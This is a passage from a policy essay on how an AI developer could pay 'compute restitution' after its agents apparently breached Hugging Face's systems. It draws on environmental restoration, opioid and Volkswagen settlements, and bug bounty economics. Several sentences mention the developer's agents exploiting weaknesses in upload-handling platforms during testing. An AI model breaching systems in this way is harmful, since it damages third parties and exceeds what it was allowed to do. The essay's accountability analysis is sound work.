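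The acreage owed depends heavily on the assumptions. If the new marsh is created five years later, the polluter owes 34 acres. At a discount rate of 10%, which the Interior Department used in the regulations at issue in *Ohio*, it owes 49 acres, because most of the gains come long after the losses. If the trustees wrongly assume that the new marsh will reach 100% of normal services from year 5, they will ask for only 23 acres, and the public will receive about 77% of what it lost.

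As NOAA notes, trustees can do all this without putting a dollar value on the lost services. But they have to assume that a single percentage can represent all the services a marsh provides, and that an acre in one place can replace an acre in another. People who fished in the damaged marsh may disagree with the second assumption if the new marsh is 50 miles away.

### The Deepwater Horizon settlement

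The largest test of this system followed the explosion of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in April 2010, which released oil from a BP well into the Gulf of Mexico. A year later, BP agreed to provide $1 billion for early restoration, before anyone had finished assessing the damage. In 2016, BP settled the government claims for $20.8 billion. Up to $8.8 billion of that was for natural resources, including the $1 billion for early restoration. According to the Deepwater Horizon Trustee Council (2026), BP makes its payments each April from 2017 to 2031.

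The Deepwater Horizon Trustee Council has one member from each of the five Gulf states and each of four federal agencies. It keeps projects consistent with a Gulf-wide restoration plan, while separate groups of trustees select projects for each state, for the open ocean and for work that crosses regions. Another group holds money for unforeseen conditions. BP doesn't choose the projects, but the public can propose them, and the trustees publish a report on each active one. The council's *2025 Annual Reports* (2026) cover 286 projects and 39 plans or other planning activities.

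By the end of 2025, more than 15 years after the spill, the trustees had received $5.54 billion, including interest, and transferred $3.34 billion to the agencies carrying out the work. Those agencies had spent $2.44 billion, less than half of what the trustees had received, according to the Deepwater Horizon Trustee Council's financial summary. Of the transferred money, 54% went to wetlands and other coastal habitats, 12% to recreation, 4% to administration and general planning, and 3% to monitoring.

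Some of the projects have produced tangible results. At the Deepwater Horizon Trustee Council's *11th Annual Public Meeting* (2026), Louisiana's representative described a Lake Borgne project that created more than 2,700 acres of marsh and took over four years to build. Florida reported that average scallop density at three sites had risen roughly 20-fold since 2016, though most of the increase came from one bay and scallop numbers fluctuate naturally.

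It is harder to say how far the Gulf has recovered. The spill injured 93 species of birds. *Strategic approach for bird restoration evaluation* (Zenzal, Randall and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan, still being developed, to assess progress for each species and identify those with too little data. The trustees published their first full review of the program in 2021 and expected to release the second in late 2026.

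The largest single project failed before it delivered anything. In 2023, Louisiana's trustees approved the Mid-Barataria Sediment Diversion, which would have reconnected the Mississippi River to its wetlands. It was meant to rebuild more than 20 square miles of land (Fortune, 2025). It would also have harmed dolphins, brown shrimp and oysters, which need saltier water, so the plan included $378 million to reduce such effects and for related measures (Deepwater Horizon Trustee Council, 2023). Louisiana abandoned the project in July 2025, citing a suspended federal permit and lawsuits, among other reasons. The trustees cut its budget from $2.26 billion to the $618.52 million they had already disbursed (Deepwater Horizon Trustee Council, *Louisiana Moves to Terminate Mid-Barataria Sediment Diversion Project*, 2025).

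Independent trustees thus kept BP from choosing its own remedy, but they did not guarantee quick or well-chosen projects. Defenders who expect attackers to have today's best hacking models within months cannot wait a few years for a better plan, as the restoration of a Gulf marsh can.

### How well restored ecosystems recover

The best-known evidence on wetlands is *Structural and Functional Loss in Restored Wetland Ecosystems* (Moreno-Mateos, Power and colleagues, 2012), a meta-analysis that combines the results of 124 studies. It compares 621 restored or newly created wetlands with 556 reference wetlands that people had disturbed less. The reference wetlands were always of the same type as the restored ones and usually next to them. The comparison uses 1,501 measurements of water, plants, animals and soil chemistry, made at known times after restoration.

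In restored wetlands, water levels and flooding seemed to recover at once, and vertebrate communities matched those in reference wetlands within five years. Plants took about 30 years to become statistically similar, and their average values stayed lower. After 20 years, the soil still stored about 50% less carbon than in reference wetlands. Even after a century, plants and animals had recovered to an average of 77% of reference levels, and chemical processes had recovered to 74% after 50 to 100 years.

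Those last two figures are less certain than they look. The data on century-old wetlands come from two studies of three sites, and the figure for chemical processes comes from two studies of seven wetlands. Almost half of all the data came from wetlands less than five years old. Moreno-Mateos and colleagues could not tell whether the older wetlands were still recovering slowly or had settled into a different state. They found that wetlands recovered faster when they were larger than 100 hectares, in warm climates, or supplied with water by rivers or tides.

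Later studies mostly show that restoration helps, but that recovery is often incomplete. *Terrestrial ecosystem restoration increases biodiversity and reduces its variability* (Atkinson, Brudvig and colleagues, 2022) combined 83 studies. Biodiversity at restored sites was 20% higher on average than at unrestored sites, but still below reference levels. *Restoration Enhances Wetland Biodiversity and Ecosystem Service Supply, but Results Are Context-Dependent* (Meli, Rey Benayas and colleagues, 2014) bases the conclusion in its title on 70 wetland studies.

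Salt marsh restoration has had better results on average. *A Global Review of Salt Marsh Restoration* (De Lauretis, De Battisti and colleagues, 2026) drew 492 measurements from 34 studies and found that restoring the tides, adding sediment or adding fertilizer each brought marshes close to natural conditions on average. Individual results varied widely, and older or larger projects did not do consistently better. Marshes restored with several methods were less like natural ones overall, although one complex combination accounted for much of that difference. The researchers warn that successful projects are more likely to be published, so the true average may be worse.

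*Hydromorphological Restoration of Streams Does Not Ensure the Recovery of Ecosystem Functioning* (Haase, Allen and colleagues, 2026) bears more directly on how to measure a remedy. The team examined 66 studies of projects that changed the shape or flow of streams, looking at nine processes, including leaf breakdown and nutrient uptake. Photosynthesis was higher in degraded streams than in reference streams, so an increase after restoration could be a bad sign. They concluded that the return of plants and animals does not prove that these processes have recovered, and that researchers have to measure each process against a suitable reference.

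Defensive work is similarly hard to measure. A grant that leads to 500 vulnerability reports may have made software safer, or the software examined may have had unusually many flaws.

### Supplemental environmental projects

In a supplemental environmental project, a company facing a penalty for breaking an environmental law agrees to carry out a beneficial project that no law requires, and the government accepts a smaller penalty in return. For example, a factory that released toxic gas might supply detection equipment to the local fire department. This is closer to compute restitution than restoring a marsh is, because the violator equips people who protect the public from the type of danger it caused.

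The US Environmental Protection Agency's 2015 policy on these projects sets three conditions that would matter for compute:

- **A link to the violation.** The project has to make similar violations less likely, reduce the harm to which the violation contributed, or reduce the overall risk to the people or environment it may have affected.
- **A limit on credit.** The penalty can generally fall by no more than 80% of the project's cost, though some outstanding projects can earn more.
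- **A minimum cash penalty.** The company must pay at least its economic gain from the violation plus 10% of the part of the penalty that reflects seriousness, or 25% of that part alone, whichever is greater.

Suppose a company faces a $1 million penalty, of which $200,000 recovers its economic gain and $800,000 reflects the seriousness of the violation. The minimum cash penalty is $280,000. A project that costs $900,000 earns a credit of $720,000, which reduces the penalty to that minimum. The company spends $1.18 million in total, $180,000 more than if it had paid only cash.

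The project therefore doesn't have to weaken deterrence if the government measures the project's cost correctly. In the earlier illustration, compute with a list price of $100 million cost OpenAI $40 million. A credit of 80% of the list price would reduce its penalty by $80 million, twice what it had spent. A credit of 80% of OpenAI's own cost would reduce the penalty by only $32 million.

Requiring a link to the violation would also narrow what OpenAI could offer. Better protection for platforms that accept uploads from strangers would address a weakness its agents used, but compute for general research on cyber defense probably would not qualify. The policy also rules out projects that consist only of a cash donation to a third party, and it makes the violator responsible for completing the work. A developer therefore could not comply by issuing credits and leaving recipients to work out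 how to use them.

These projects have limits as a precedent. The government cannot require one without the violator's agreement, and the Justice Department's policy on third-party payments may now restrict their use in federal cases. A finished project also shows only that the violator did the work, since the fire department may own better detectors without having prevented any injuries.

### Where the comparison with security breaks down

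An ecologist can compare a damaged marsh with a healthy one nearby. Security has no comparable reference, because a company that suffers no break-ins may have excellent defenses or may not have attracted an attacker.

Habitat equivalency analysis would be difficult to apply to the July breach. Computer systems might replace acres, and days of safe operation might replace services. But a day of safe operation is worth much more at a hospital than at a hobbyist's website, so V<sub>I</sub> / V<sub>P</sub> would no longer drop out of the equation. Someone would have to set that ratio for every pair of systems, which would bring back the value judgments the method was meant to avoid.

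Even with an agreed unit, the analysis might produce a small bill, because the attack lasted only days and apparently left Hugging Face's public models and datasets intact. Protecting similar systems for a similar period would probably cost far less than $100 million. Most of Delangue's figure therefore has to rest on attacks that might happen to other people. Trustees do not count possible future spills when they measure what a spill has destroyed.

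Restored habitat also tends to last. In the marsh example, about 90% of the new marsh's benefit came from years 5 to 14. A defensive tool may lose much of its value sooner because attackers, unlike oil, can respond to it. They can study the tool and change their methods, or they can move to another target. If an attacker who can't get into one water utility tries another, protecting the first partly shifts the harm.

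Security has one advantage, because a patch to a widely used software library can protect every organization that installs it, while an acre of marsh mostly benefits the area around it. That makes the geographic link less useful. A better rule for AI incidents would tie the remedy to the type of weakness involved, such as the handling of uploaded datasets or exposed credentials, wherever other organizations have it.

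Several institutional features of environmental restoration could still work for compute restitution. The differences between the two matter more for the size and timing of the restitution than for who should control it.

| Feature | Does it carry over? | How it would work after an AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| Independent trustees | Yes | People with security expertise choose the recipients, while the developer supplies resources and technical knowledge |
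| A link to the harm | Yes, by type of weakness instead of place | Projects address flaws like those the AI system used |
| A cash floor | Yes | The developer pays the victim's losses and any minimum penalty in money before it earns credit for compute |
| Monitoring | In part | Trustees can check delivery, use and installed patches, but not the number of attacks prevented |
| A formula for equivalent services | No | Trustees would need a budget based on specific repairs |
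| Payments over 15 years | No | Most of the help would arrive after the threat had changed |

The developer could still take part in the technical work. In *Ohio*, challengers objected that letting polluters carry out damage assessments was like letting a defendant help decide what it owed. The D.C. Circuit upheld the practice because the trustees directed the work and made the final decisions. OpenAI's engineers could likewise help identify which other platforms had the weaknesses the company's agents exploited, as long as the trustees could check the agent traces themselves.

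Trustees would also need a rule for projects that fail. When Louisiana cancelled its diversion, the unused money stayed available for other restoration in the state instead of going back to BP. A compute agreement could likewise return unused capacity to the trustees, or require the developer to pay its cash value if the recipients cannot use it in time.

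## What promised compute is worth and how a payer can game it

A promise of $100 million in compute can cost a developer anything from a few million dollars to the full amount, and recipients may get much less than $100 million of benefit. A developer that controls the price, the product and the schedule can make its contribution look larger than it is. Contract terms can prevent most of this, but each one makes the deal more expensive or less attractive to the developer.

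### From list price to cost

OpenAI's investigation of the breach gives a rough price for compute. In August, its staff said they had spent 3 million GPU-hours (hours of use of one AI chip) on the work. Experts' estimates of the cost ranged from $4 million to $15 million, and Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, thought about $7 million was a safe estimate. The experts' range implies a price of $1.33 per GPU-hour if OpenAI used Nvidia's older Hopper chips and $5 if it used the newer Blackwell chips.

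At those rates, $100 million pays for 20 million to 75 million GPU-hours. The same amount in credits for OpenAI's hosted models provides less compute, because the price of credits includes OpenAI's margin. *OpenAI Is Getting More Efficient at Running Its AI, Internal Financials Show* (Muppidi) put this margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of running models for paying users, at about 70% in October 2025. At that margin, $100 million of credits provides about $30 million of compute, or 6 million to 22.5 million GPU-hours. Delangue's request could mean either chip-hours or credits, so an agreement would have to specify which. It would also have to name the type of chip, since a Blackwell does more work per hour than a Hopper.

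The 30% figure is approximate. It dates from October 2025 and averages ChatGPT subscriptions with sales to companies, which may have different margins. The figure also varies by developer. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly dramatically improved its compute profit margins* gives an expected margin of 53% for Anthropic at the end of 2025, so the same credits would have cost Anthropic about $47 million.

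The table below estimates what $100 million of credits would cost OpenAI when its chips are idle, rented for the purpose or busy, using the following assumptions:

- Serving the credits costs 30% of the list price, including the rent on the chips.
- If chips are idle, the only extra cost is electricity and other running costs, which make up a sixth of the cost of serving.
- If all chips are busy, each credit displaces a customer who would have paid the list price.
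- OpenAI can use or sell the capacity behind any credits that recipients leave unused.
- Recipients value each dollar of credit they use at 70 cents, as in the earlier illustration.

| State of OpenAI's capacity | Cost if recipients use all the credits | Cost if they use half |
|---|---|---|
| Chips are idle | $5 million | $2.5 million |
| OpenAI rents extra chips for the purpose | $30 million | $15 million |
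| All chips are busy | $100 million | $50 million |
| Value to recipients in every case | $70 million | $35 million |

If OpenAI had idle chips and recipients left half their credits unused, it could announce a $100 million contribution that cost it $2.5 million. If its chips were busy instead, it would give up $50 million to provide $35 million of value, and both sides would do better with cash. If OpenAI had to reserve chips for the recipients, it would save little when credits went unused.

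OpenAI could also take the compute from its own research. Forlini cautions that it may have done this for the investigation, in which case it spent nothing extra. A grant made this way would slow OpenAI's research, and an outsider would find it very hard to price that loss.

One safeguard is to value the grant at marginal cost, meaning the extra cost of supplying it. To reach $100 million on that basis, OpenAI would have to supply about $333 million of credits if it rented the chips, and $2 billion if it had idle ones. Defenders probably could not use $2 billion of credits. This safeguard also requires an auditor with access to OpenAI's confidential costs, which would change whenever demand for its chips changed. It would be simpler to value the credits at a fixed discount from the list price, agreed in advance.

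### Teva's naloxone and the cash option

US states accepted part of a remedy in kind when they settled claims that drug companies had fueled the opioid epidemic. The Wisconsin Department of Justice announced that Teva, an Israeli manufacturer, would pay up to $4.25 billion in cash over 13 years. Teva would also provide up to $1.2 billion of naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses, over 10 years. The $1.2 billion is the naloxone's wholesale acquisition cost, in effect the manufacturer's list price. Each state could take cash instead, but only at 20% of that price, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *TEVA Payment Flow* (2025). If every state took cash, Teva would pay $240 million. The $4.25 billion already includes this sum, so adding $1.2 billion to it counts the same obligation twice.

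Later opioid settlements used similar rates. PEC's *Overview of Remaining Manufacturer Settlements* (2025), a memo from the committee of lawyers leading the federal cases, describes deals with nine more companies, three of which offered medicines as well as cash.

| Company | Medicines at list price | Maximum cash instead | Conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teva | $1.2 billion | $240 million | 20% |
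| Amneal | $180 million | $45 million | 25% |
| Indivior | $140 million | $35 million | 25% |
| Hikma | $35 million | $7 million | 20% |

PEC values the nine deals at just under $1.2 billion in total, counting the medicines at list price. If every state took cash, the total would be $931 million. More than a fifth of the higher figure therefore depends on the price the companies set for their own products.

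These conversion rates came from bargaining and don't show what the medicines cost to make, but they let each state take money instead. A state should take the naloxone if it is worth more to the state than 20 cents per dollar of list price, and take the money if it already has plenty. At Teva's rate, a recipient could exchange $100 million of compute for $20 million in cash. A rate of 30% would match OpenAI's estimated average cost.

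The default for recipients that make no choice also matters. Under Amneal's terms, a state that doesn't choose within 30 days receives its whole share in medicines (National Opioid Settlement, *Settling States Plan for Acceptance and Delivery of Settlement Product*, 2025). Hikma's terms use the same wording (National Opioid Settlement, 2026). States have lawyers to watch such deadlines, but a small water utility may not. In a compute settlement, cash would be a safer default for organizations that never reply, since they are also the least likely to use credits.

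A cash option is expensive for a developer with idle chips. If all recipients took cash at 30%, OpenAI's cost would rise from $5 million to $30 million. The company would probably then offer a smaller grant or a lower rate. Setting the rate too high also removes the advantage of paying in kind, because recipients who value credits at 70 cents on the dollar would all choose cash at 80 cents.

### Free products that capture a market

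A developer may gain more from giving away its own product than the product costs to supply. In November 2001, Microsoft offered to equip poor schools in order to settle more than 100 private lawsuits accusing it of overcharging for Windows. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Reaches Settlement in 100 Class Action Lawsuits* (2001) described a five-year, $1 billion plan to give 12,500 schools cash, hardware, training, support and software. Microsoft expected the settlement to reduce its earnings by $550 million.

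Judge J. Frederick Motz rejected the plan in January 2002. According to CRN's *Judge Scuttles Microsoft Private Suit Settlement*, he called it "thinly funded" and thought it could flood part of the school market with Microsoft software. Apple was stronger than Microsoft in that market. Dawn's *Judge scuttles Microsoft proposal* (2002) reported that opponents had argued the plan would cost Microsoft much less than $1 billion because so much of it was Microsoft's own software. The $550 million charge is consistent with their argument, though accounting charges don't always match economic costs.

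Trotter (2002), in *Microsoft's Technology-Giveaway Plan Rejected*, reported that Motz seemed to accept the basic idea of payment in kind and allowed the two sides to bring a revised plan. His objections concerned how much money the plan contained and whose products the schools would receive.

Microsoft's later offer to the US government is a closer parallel to the OpenAI case, because it followed a cyberattack that exploited a flaw in a Microsoft product. In the SolarWinds attack, which became public in late 2020, Russian hackers stole data from several federal agencies. At a White House summit in 2021, Microsoft pledged $150 million in technical services to improve the government's security. ProPublica found in 2024, partly from interviews with eight former employees, that Microsoft also intended the offer to win business.

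Microsoft gave agencies its most advanced security features free for up to a year and sent consultants to install them. The license that included these features normally cost nearly 60% more than the one many agencies had. Microsoft had tried for years to sell them the upgrade, with little success. According to former salespeople, every Defense Department customer that accepted the offer was paying for the upgrade by 2023. Salespeople also advised agencies to save money by dropping competitors' products. The security companies Trellix and Proofpoint told ProPublica they had lost federal business as a result.

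Microsoft replied that it had acted at the government's urgent request, that agencies were free to choose other suppliers, and that customers kept the upgrades because they worked well. The Defense Department's chief information officer at the time also defended the choice, saying the product worked. Both accounts may be right, since an upgrade can improve security and still make it expensive to switch suppliers. In December 2024, Android Authority's *Microsoft faces FTC investigation for reeling in federal contracts with freebies* reported that the FTC was examining whether the company's bundling had broken antitrust law. Microsoft denied wrongdoing. In a 2025 follow-up, ProPublica cited a source who said rivals were still losing the chance to compete for federal contracts.

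If OpenAI paid Hugging Face's community in credits for its own models, it would be giving free products to people who might otherwise use the open models that Hugging Face hosts. The most direct safeguard is to let recipients choose their supplier. OpenAI would fund vouchers that they could spend with any cloud company or AI developer.

Letting recipients choose their provider is expensive for OpenAI, because it would pay other companies' prices instead of its own costs. If it will spend no more than $30 million, it could offer either $100 million of its own credits, which recipients value at $70 million, or $30 million of vouchers. Recipients should insist on vouchers only if they expect dependence on OpenAI to cost them more than $40 million later. It easily could for a monitoring system that a hospital will run for ten years, but probably wouldn't for a one-time code review.

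Cheaper terms can reduce the dependence but not remove it. The agreement could ban automatic renewal, cap the price after the free period, and require OpenAI to store results and settings in formats that competing products can read. OpenAI would lose some future sales, and its engineers would have to build and maintain export tools.

### Additionality and Volkswagen's charging network

A developer can also satisfy an agreement by counting aid it had already planned. Suppose OpenAI intended to give defenders $60 million of free access next year, then agrees to provide $100 million as compute restitution and counts the $60 million toward that total. Defenders receive only $40 million more than they would have anyway, which costs OpenAI about $12 million at 30% of the list price. This is a practical concern because any later grant to defenders would resemble the $1 billion pledge OpenAI made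 in September.

The most detailed rules against relabeling may be those that the US government and California negotiated with Volkswagen, which had sold diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. *The ZEV Investment Commitment* (2016), an appendix to the consent decree, required Volkswagen to invest $2 billion over up to 10 years in charging stations and other support for zero-emission vehicles, with $800 million of it for California. The California Air Resources Board's *Electrify America’s California ZEV Investment Plan* (2024) shows that this investment was separate from compensation for car owners and from a trust that paid to offset the pollution.

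Volkswagen received credit for money it spent, not for the list price of what it provided. It could not count:

- spending that its management had approved before 18 September 2015, the day US regulators publicly accused it of cheating
- spending required by contracts it had signed before the government filed the decree in court
- joint charging projects with other carmakers
- anything the law already required, or that Volkswagen expected the law to require during the period of the plan

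Volkswagen had to certify that its projects met these conditions. An independent accounting firm then checked the spending. The government chose the firm from three that Volkswagen proposed. Volkswagen paid the firm's fee, which did not count toward the $2 billion. The firm had to promise not to work for Volkswagen for at least two years afterwards. Volkswagen also could not buy services from its own affiliates if an outside company offered the same quality for much less, which made it harder for Volkswagen to inflate costs by paying itself.

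A rule that excluded only plans from before July 2026 might let OpenAI count its $1 billion program toward the remedy, since it announced that program after the breach. The agreement would need to exclude every program OpenAI had announced before signing. It should also set a baseline for OpenAI's total support to defenders. Otherwise, OpenAI could supply the new compute and quietly cut an older program.

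A strict baseline also has a drawback for defenders. If help given before a settlement never counts, a developer has a reason to withhold help until it has a deal. The agreement could give partial credit for emergency support in the first weeks after an incident, if the developer labeled it as emergency support at the time. Outsiders would find the baseline hard to check, as with T-Mobile's promise of "incremental" spending.

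Volkswagen's decree also had rules against favoring its own cars. The company's chargers had to work with other brands. Stations at or next to its dealerships did not count, and its publicity for electric vehicles could not promote Volkswagen models. However, Volkswagen alone chose the national projects. It had to ask states and cities for suggestions but did not have to follow them.

The result was useful, but it also gave Volkswagen a strong position in a new business. In E&E News' *How Volkswagen turned from diesel pariah into electric gorilla*, California's chief air regulator, Mary Nichols, praised Volkswagen's subsidiary Electrify America for spending more on public charging than anyone had before. *GOP Lawmakers Support VW’s Electric Competition At D.C. Hearing* (Stern, 2016) reports that potential competitors tried and failed to reopen the deal in 2016. The brand rules protected drivers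 of other cars but not other charging companies. Similarly, if OpenAI supplied chips and let recipients run any model on them, other model developers could compete, but cloud companies would still lose business.

An independent administrator could prevent more of this by choosing the recipients and projects, as the Gulf trustees do. Those trustees spent 4% of the money they transferred on administration and general planning, which would be $4 million for a $100 million fund. Delay may be a bigger drawback, since an administrator would have to hire experts, invite applications and compare them before anyone received compute.

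### Credits that nobody uses

Unused credits save the developer money, so it may have little reason to make them easy to use. Even a developer that wants people to use its product can fail to persuade them. Before its White House offer, Microsoft gave federal customers a free one-year trial of Advanced Audit, a tool for detecting and investigating attacks. Steve Faehl, who leads security for Microsoft's federal business, told ProPublica that the company was surprised by how few took it up. A former salesperson explained that installing new software and retraining staff is a nuisance even if the software is free. For that reason, Microsoft included consultants in the White House offer.

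Class actions have had this problem for longer. In a coupon settlement, the people harmed receive discounts on the defendant's products instead of money, and many never use them. If their lawyers earn a percentage of the coupons' face value, the lawyers profit even if nobody redeems one. The Class Action Fairness Act of 2005 addressed this by basing the coupon portion of the lawyers' fee on the value of the coupons redeemed. For example, a 20% fee on $100 million of coupons would fall from $20 million to $10 million if people used only half. The act also allows judges to require that part of the value of unclaimed coupons go to charities or public bodies.

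A compute agreement could similarly give OpenAI credit only for what defenders use. That would give OpenAI a reason to provide training and simple tools, but also to encourage waste. A platform could use up millions of dollars of credits by scanning the same code every night. Volkswagen had to report how much electricity each charger supplied and how often drivers used it. An administrator could ask for comparable figures on compute, but would also need to examine a sample of the work to see whether it had any value.

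Volkswagen's decree also required the company to pay a penalty if it had invested less than $600 million of the national money after two of the four investment periods. The penalty equaled the shortfall, and the company still had to make the missing investments. The states that settled with Teva, by contrast, get only 20% of the list price for naloxone they decline. The difference makes sense because a payer is at fault if it fails to deliver but may not be if recipients decline its offer. A compute agreement could use both rules. At a 30% conversion rate, OpenAI would pay recipients $15 million if they declined half of a $100 million grant, but it would owe $50 million if it failed to supply that half.

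Transferable credits would also reduce waste, because a utility that couldn't use its share could pass it to a software maintainer who could. But the administrator would lose some control over who used the credits, and recipients might sell them to companies with no connection to defense, or to criminals. Restricting transfers to organizations the administrator had approved would reduce that risk, but it would add paperwork and leave fewer eligible recipients.

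### Expiry dates and falling costs

A short deadline makes credits cheaper for the developer because fewer people can use them in time. A small organization may need several months to get approval, train its staff and find uses for the tool. The credits may also expire just as it begins to depend on them. Microsoft's free upgrades lasted no more than a year, long enough for agencies to install them and start relying on them.

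A long schedule can also favor the developer, because the cost of providing AI services tends to fall. According to Muppidi, OpenAI's margin was roughly 35% in January 2024, 52% at the end of that year, and 70% in October 2025. At those margins, credits with a list price of $100 million would have cost OpenAI $65 million to serve in January 2024 and $30 million in October 2025. By waiting those 21 months, it could have cut the cost of keeping its promise by more than half. The true saving may be smaller, since The Decoder attributes part of the margin improvement to a more expensive subscription.

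A minimum amount for each quarter would prevent such delays. The credits could remain valid for two years, so that recipients had time to prepare. When recipients use the credits, OpenAI should charge them the lowest price it charges any comparable customer, so that they benefit from price cuts. These terms would require OpenAI to keep capacity available for an uncertain number of users, which could become much more expensive than it expected if demand for its chips rose sharply.

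### Credits that keep customers from leaving

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. NBC Connecticut reported that CrowdStrike then offered customers "commitment packages", which could include discounts, more flexible payment or longer subscriptions. CrowdStrike estimated that these incentives would reduce its subscription revenue by $30 million in each of the two remaining quarters of its financial year. The $60 million total was about 1.5% of its expected revenue for the year.

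Delta Air Lines alone put its losses from the outage at $500 million, according to S&P Global, which also noted that CrowdStrike's contracts contained terms limiting its liability. The $60 million doesn't include every cost of the packages, some of which fell in later years, but it shows how small credits can be compared with the losses that prompt them. An extended subscription is also worthless to a customer that wants to leave. CrowdStrike was entitled to use these voluntary commercial offers to keep customers, but they would be a poor model for a remedy.

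Compute restitution would not become a retention offer if the developer paid the victim's proven losses in cash first and did not require anyone who accepted credits to give up a legal claim or buy anything else. OpenAI might offer Hugging Face a smaller grant if Hugging Face remained free to sue, because much of what a developer wants from a settlement is protection from lawsuits. Hugging Face could reasonably give up its own claims for a larger grant, but it should not be able to give up other recipients' claims.

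### Profiting from the demand for defense

An incident can create customers for the developer that caused it. In the SolarWinds attack, Russian hackers used a flaw that one of Microsoft's own engineers had warned about for years. Faehl told ProPublica that sales of Microsoft's advanced security license had been slow because federal customers wrongly thought they were already secure, and that the attack was "a wakeup call". After the attack, the government began paying for an upgrade it had resisted.

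Fear of AI attacks is having a similar effect on the wider security industry. In August 2026, CrowdStrike reported the best quarter in its history. Its chief executive, George Kurtz, said that "the Mythos moment", a reference to an Anthropic model, had convinced the mass market that AI needs security. CrowdStrike did not build Mythos, but a developer such as OpenAI sells both powerful models and protection against what such models can do.

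At a 70% margin, OpenAI would need about $43 million of later sales to recover the $30 million cost of a $100 million grant. If it had used idle chips and spent only $5 million, it would need about $7 million. Sales above the break-even amount would leave OpenAI better off than if it had given nothing, so the grant would do nothing to deter careless testing.

The developer can gain public credit as well. The Straits Times put the full sum in its headline, *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026), and mentioned the Hugging Face breach under the photograph. OpenAI describes the $1 billion as covering subsidized access, training, technical support and partnerships, so the figure doesn't measure what the program costs the company. Good publicity for a remedy reduces the penalty for the harm, even when it is reasonable for the company to get credit for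 useful work.

Volkswagen's decree offers a partial answer. It allowed educational materials to name Volkswagen as their sponsor, but not prominently. A compute agreement could require that whenever OpenAI announced the list price, it also published its own cost and the amount recipients had used. OpenAI would be reluctant to reveal its costs to competitors, so an auditor might have to publish a range.

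The agreement could limit OpenAI's later profits from recipients by requiring it to serve them at cost for several years after the credits run out, or to pay part of those profits into the fund. Both terms weaken OpenAI's incentive to make a product that recipients want to keep using. The second also requires the administrator to work out which sales resulted from the grant and which OpenAI would have made anyway. A minimum cash payment, like the one in the EPA's policy on supplemental projects, is easier to enforce because it doesn't depend on what recipients buy later.

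### Which terms to ask for first

A developer that can refuse a deal will not accept all these terms, and a cash option is probably the best one to demand first. If recipients can exchange their credits for money at a rate close to the developer's average cost, they can turn down a product that is overpriced, hard to use or likely to lock them in. Nobody has to forecast future profits to set this term, and it costs the developer nothing extra if it would otherwise have had to rent chips to supply the compute.

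A cash option doesn't stop a payer from relabeling existing spending, so the next priority should be a baseline that shows whether the grant is new money. In OpenAI's case, this matters more than the stated size of the grant, because $100 million taken from an existing $1 billion program would give defenders nothing new. Free choice of supplier is the most expensive term. It is also the easiest to give up for short projects, but recipients who plan to build permanent defenses have good reason to insist on it.

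## What bug bounties show about buying security findings

Compute, model access and red-team time can all be used to look for vulnerabilities. Bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay outsiders who report vulnerabilities, already put a market price on that work. Because software owners pay only for reports they accept, bounty records give a fair idea of what a finding costs and how many more a bigger budget would buy. Records since early 2026 also give an idea of what happens to software teams when findings become very cheap.

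### What a finding costs

The main studies date from before AI did much of the searching, so their prices describe a market of human hunters.

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of bounties for the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Google paid about $580,000 for 501 Chrome reports, an average of about $1,160 each. Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190 Firefox reports, an average of about $3,000 each. Bounty reports accounted for about a quarter of the vulnerabilities that the two companies fixed and announced in those years.

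Each program cost about $190,000 a year, not much more than the $150,000 Finifter and colleagues assumed for one security engineer's salary and overhead. One engineer would probably have found far fewer flaws. SecurityWeek's summary of the study said bounties were between two and hundreds of times more cost-effective than hiring experts. However, the program totals include only rewards, not the cost of staff to read the reports, including the bad ones.

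Most people who earned a reward earned only one. Bounties therefore seem to work by attracting many people who each notice something different, which a small hired team can't easily copy.

Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public programs on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for other organizations. Each flaw a hunter found sharply lowered the chance of finding another in the same program, and rewards could not reasonably rise fast enough to compensate. Hunters therefore had good reason to move to newly launched programs, where the easy flaws had not yet been found. This is a reason to direct a remedy at software that nobody has searched much, rather than software that already has a busy bounty.

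Sridhar and Ng (2021) used HackerOne's private data to estimate how the number of valid reports responds to the reward. Companies may raise rewards when reports decline, which would distort a simple comparison, so Sridhar and Ng used instrumental variables, a statistical method that isolates changes in the reward unrelated to how many flaws are left. They found a median elasticity between 0.1 and 0.2, which means that a 10% higher reward brings only 1% to 2% more valid reports.

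Suppose a program receives 100 valid reports a year at $1,000 each. At those elasticities, doubling the reward would bring 107 to 115 reports and raise the total cost from $100,000 to between $214,000 and $230,000. Each extra report would cost roughly $9,000 to $16,000. Delangue's $100 million would pay for about 33,000 findings at Mozilla's average price, but raising rewards in existing programs would not buy that many, because most of the money would go to people who would have reported the same flaws for less.

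### Whether finding flaws makes anyone safer

Rescorla (2004; journal version 2005), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, questioned the assumption behind the market for security findings, that finding flaws makes users safer. Rescorla argued that if a well-meaning researcher finds a flaw and keeps quiet, it leads to no break-ins until an attacker learns of it too. Publishing a fix tells every attacker where the flaw was, and some users install the fix late or never.

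Searching for flaws protects people only if attackers would have found many of the same ones, or if the search gradually uses up the supply. Rescorla looked for signs of depletion in the records of several operating systems, but could not rule out that people had kept finding flaws at a constant rate for years.

Critics disputed the premise that two searchers rarely find the same flaw. One wrote on a mailing list that long experience suggested the opposite, and Rescorla replied that the question was open and had not been studied enough. Cramer (2004) objected in a post to the Bugtraq mailing list to setting the chance of rediscovery at or near zero for most flaws.

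Two groups later estimated how often other people find the same vulnerabilities. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND Corporation report, Ablon and Bogart studied a private stockpile of zero-days, vulnerabilities that the software's maker doesn't know about. According to CyberScoop, other people had found 0.87% of a given stockpile after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years.

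In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) counted how often two different parties reported the same flaw to its maker. The overall rate was 12.7% across more than 2,600 vulnerabilities in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. They also cite Andy Ozment's earlier estimate of just under 8%, based on Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004.

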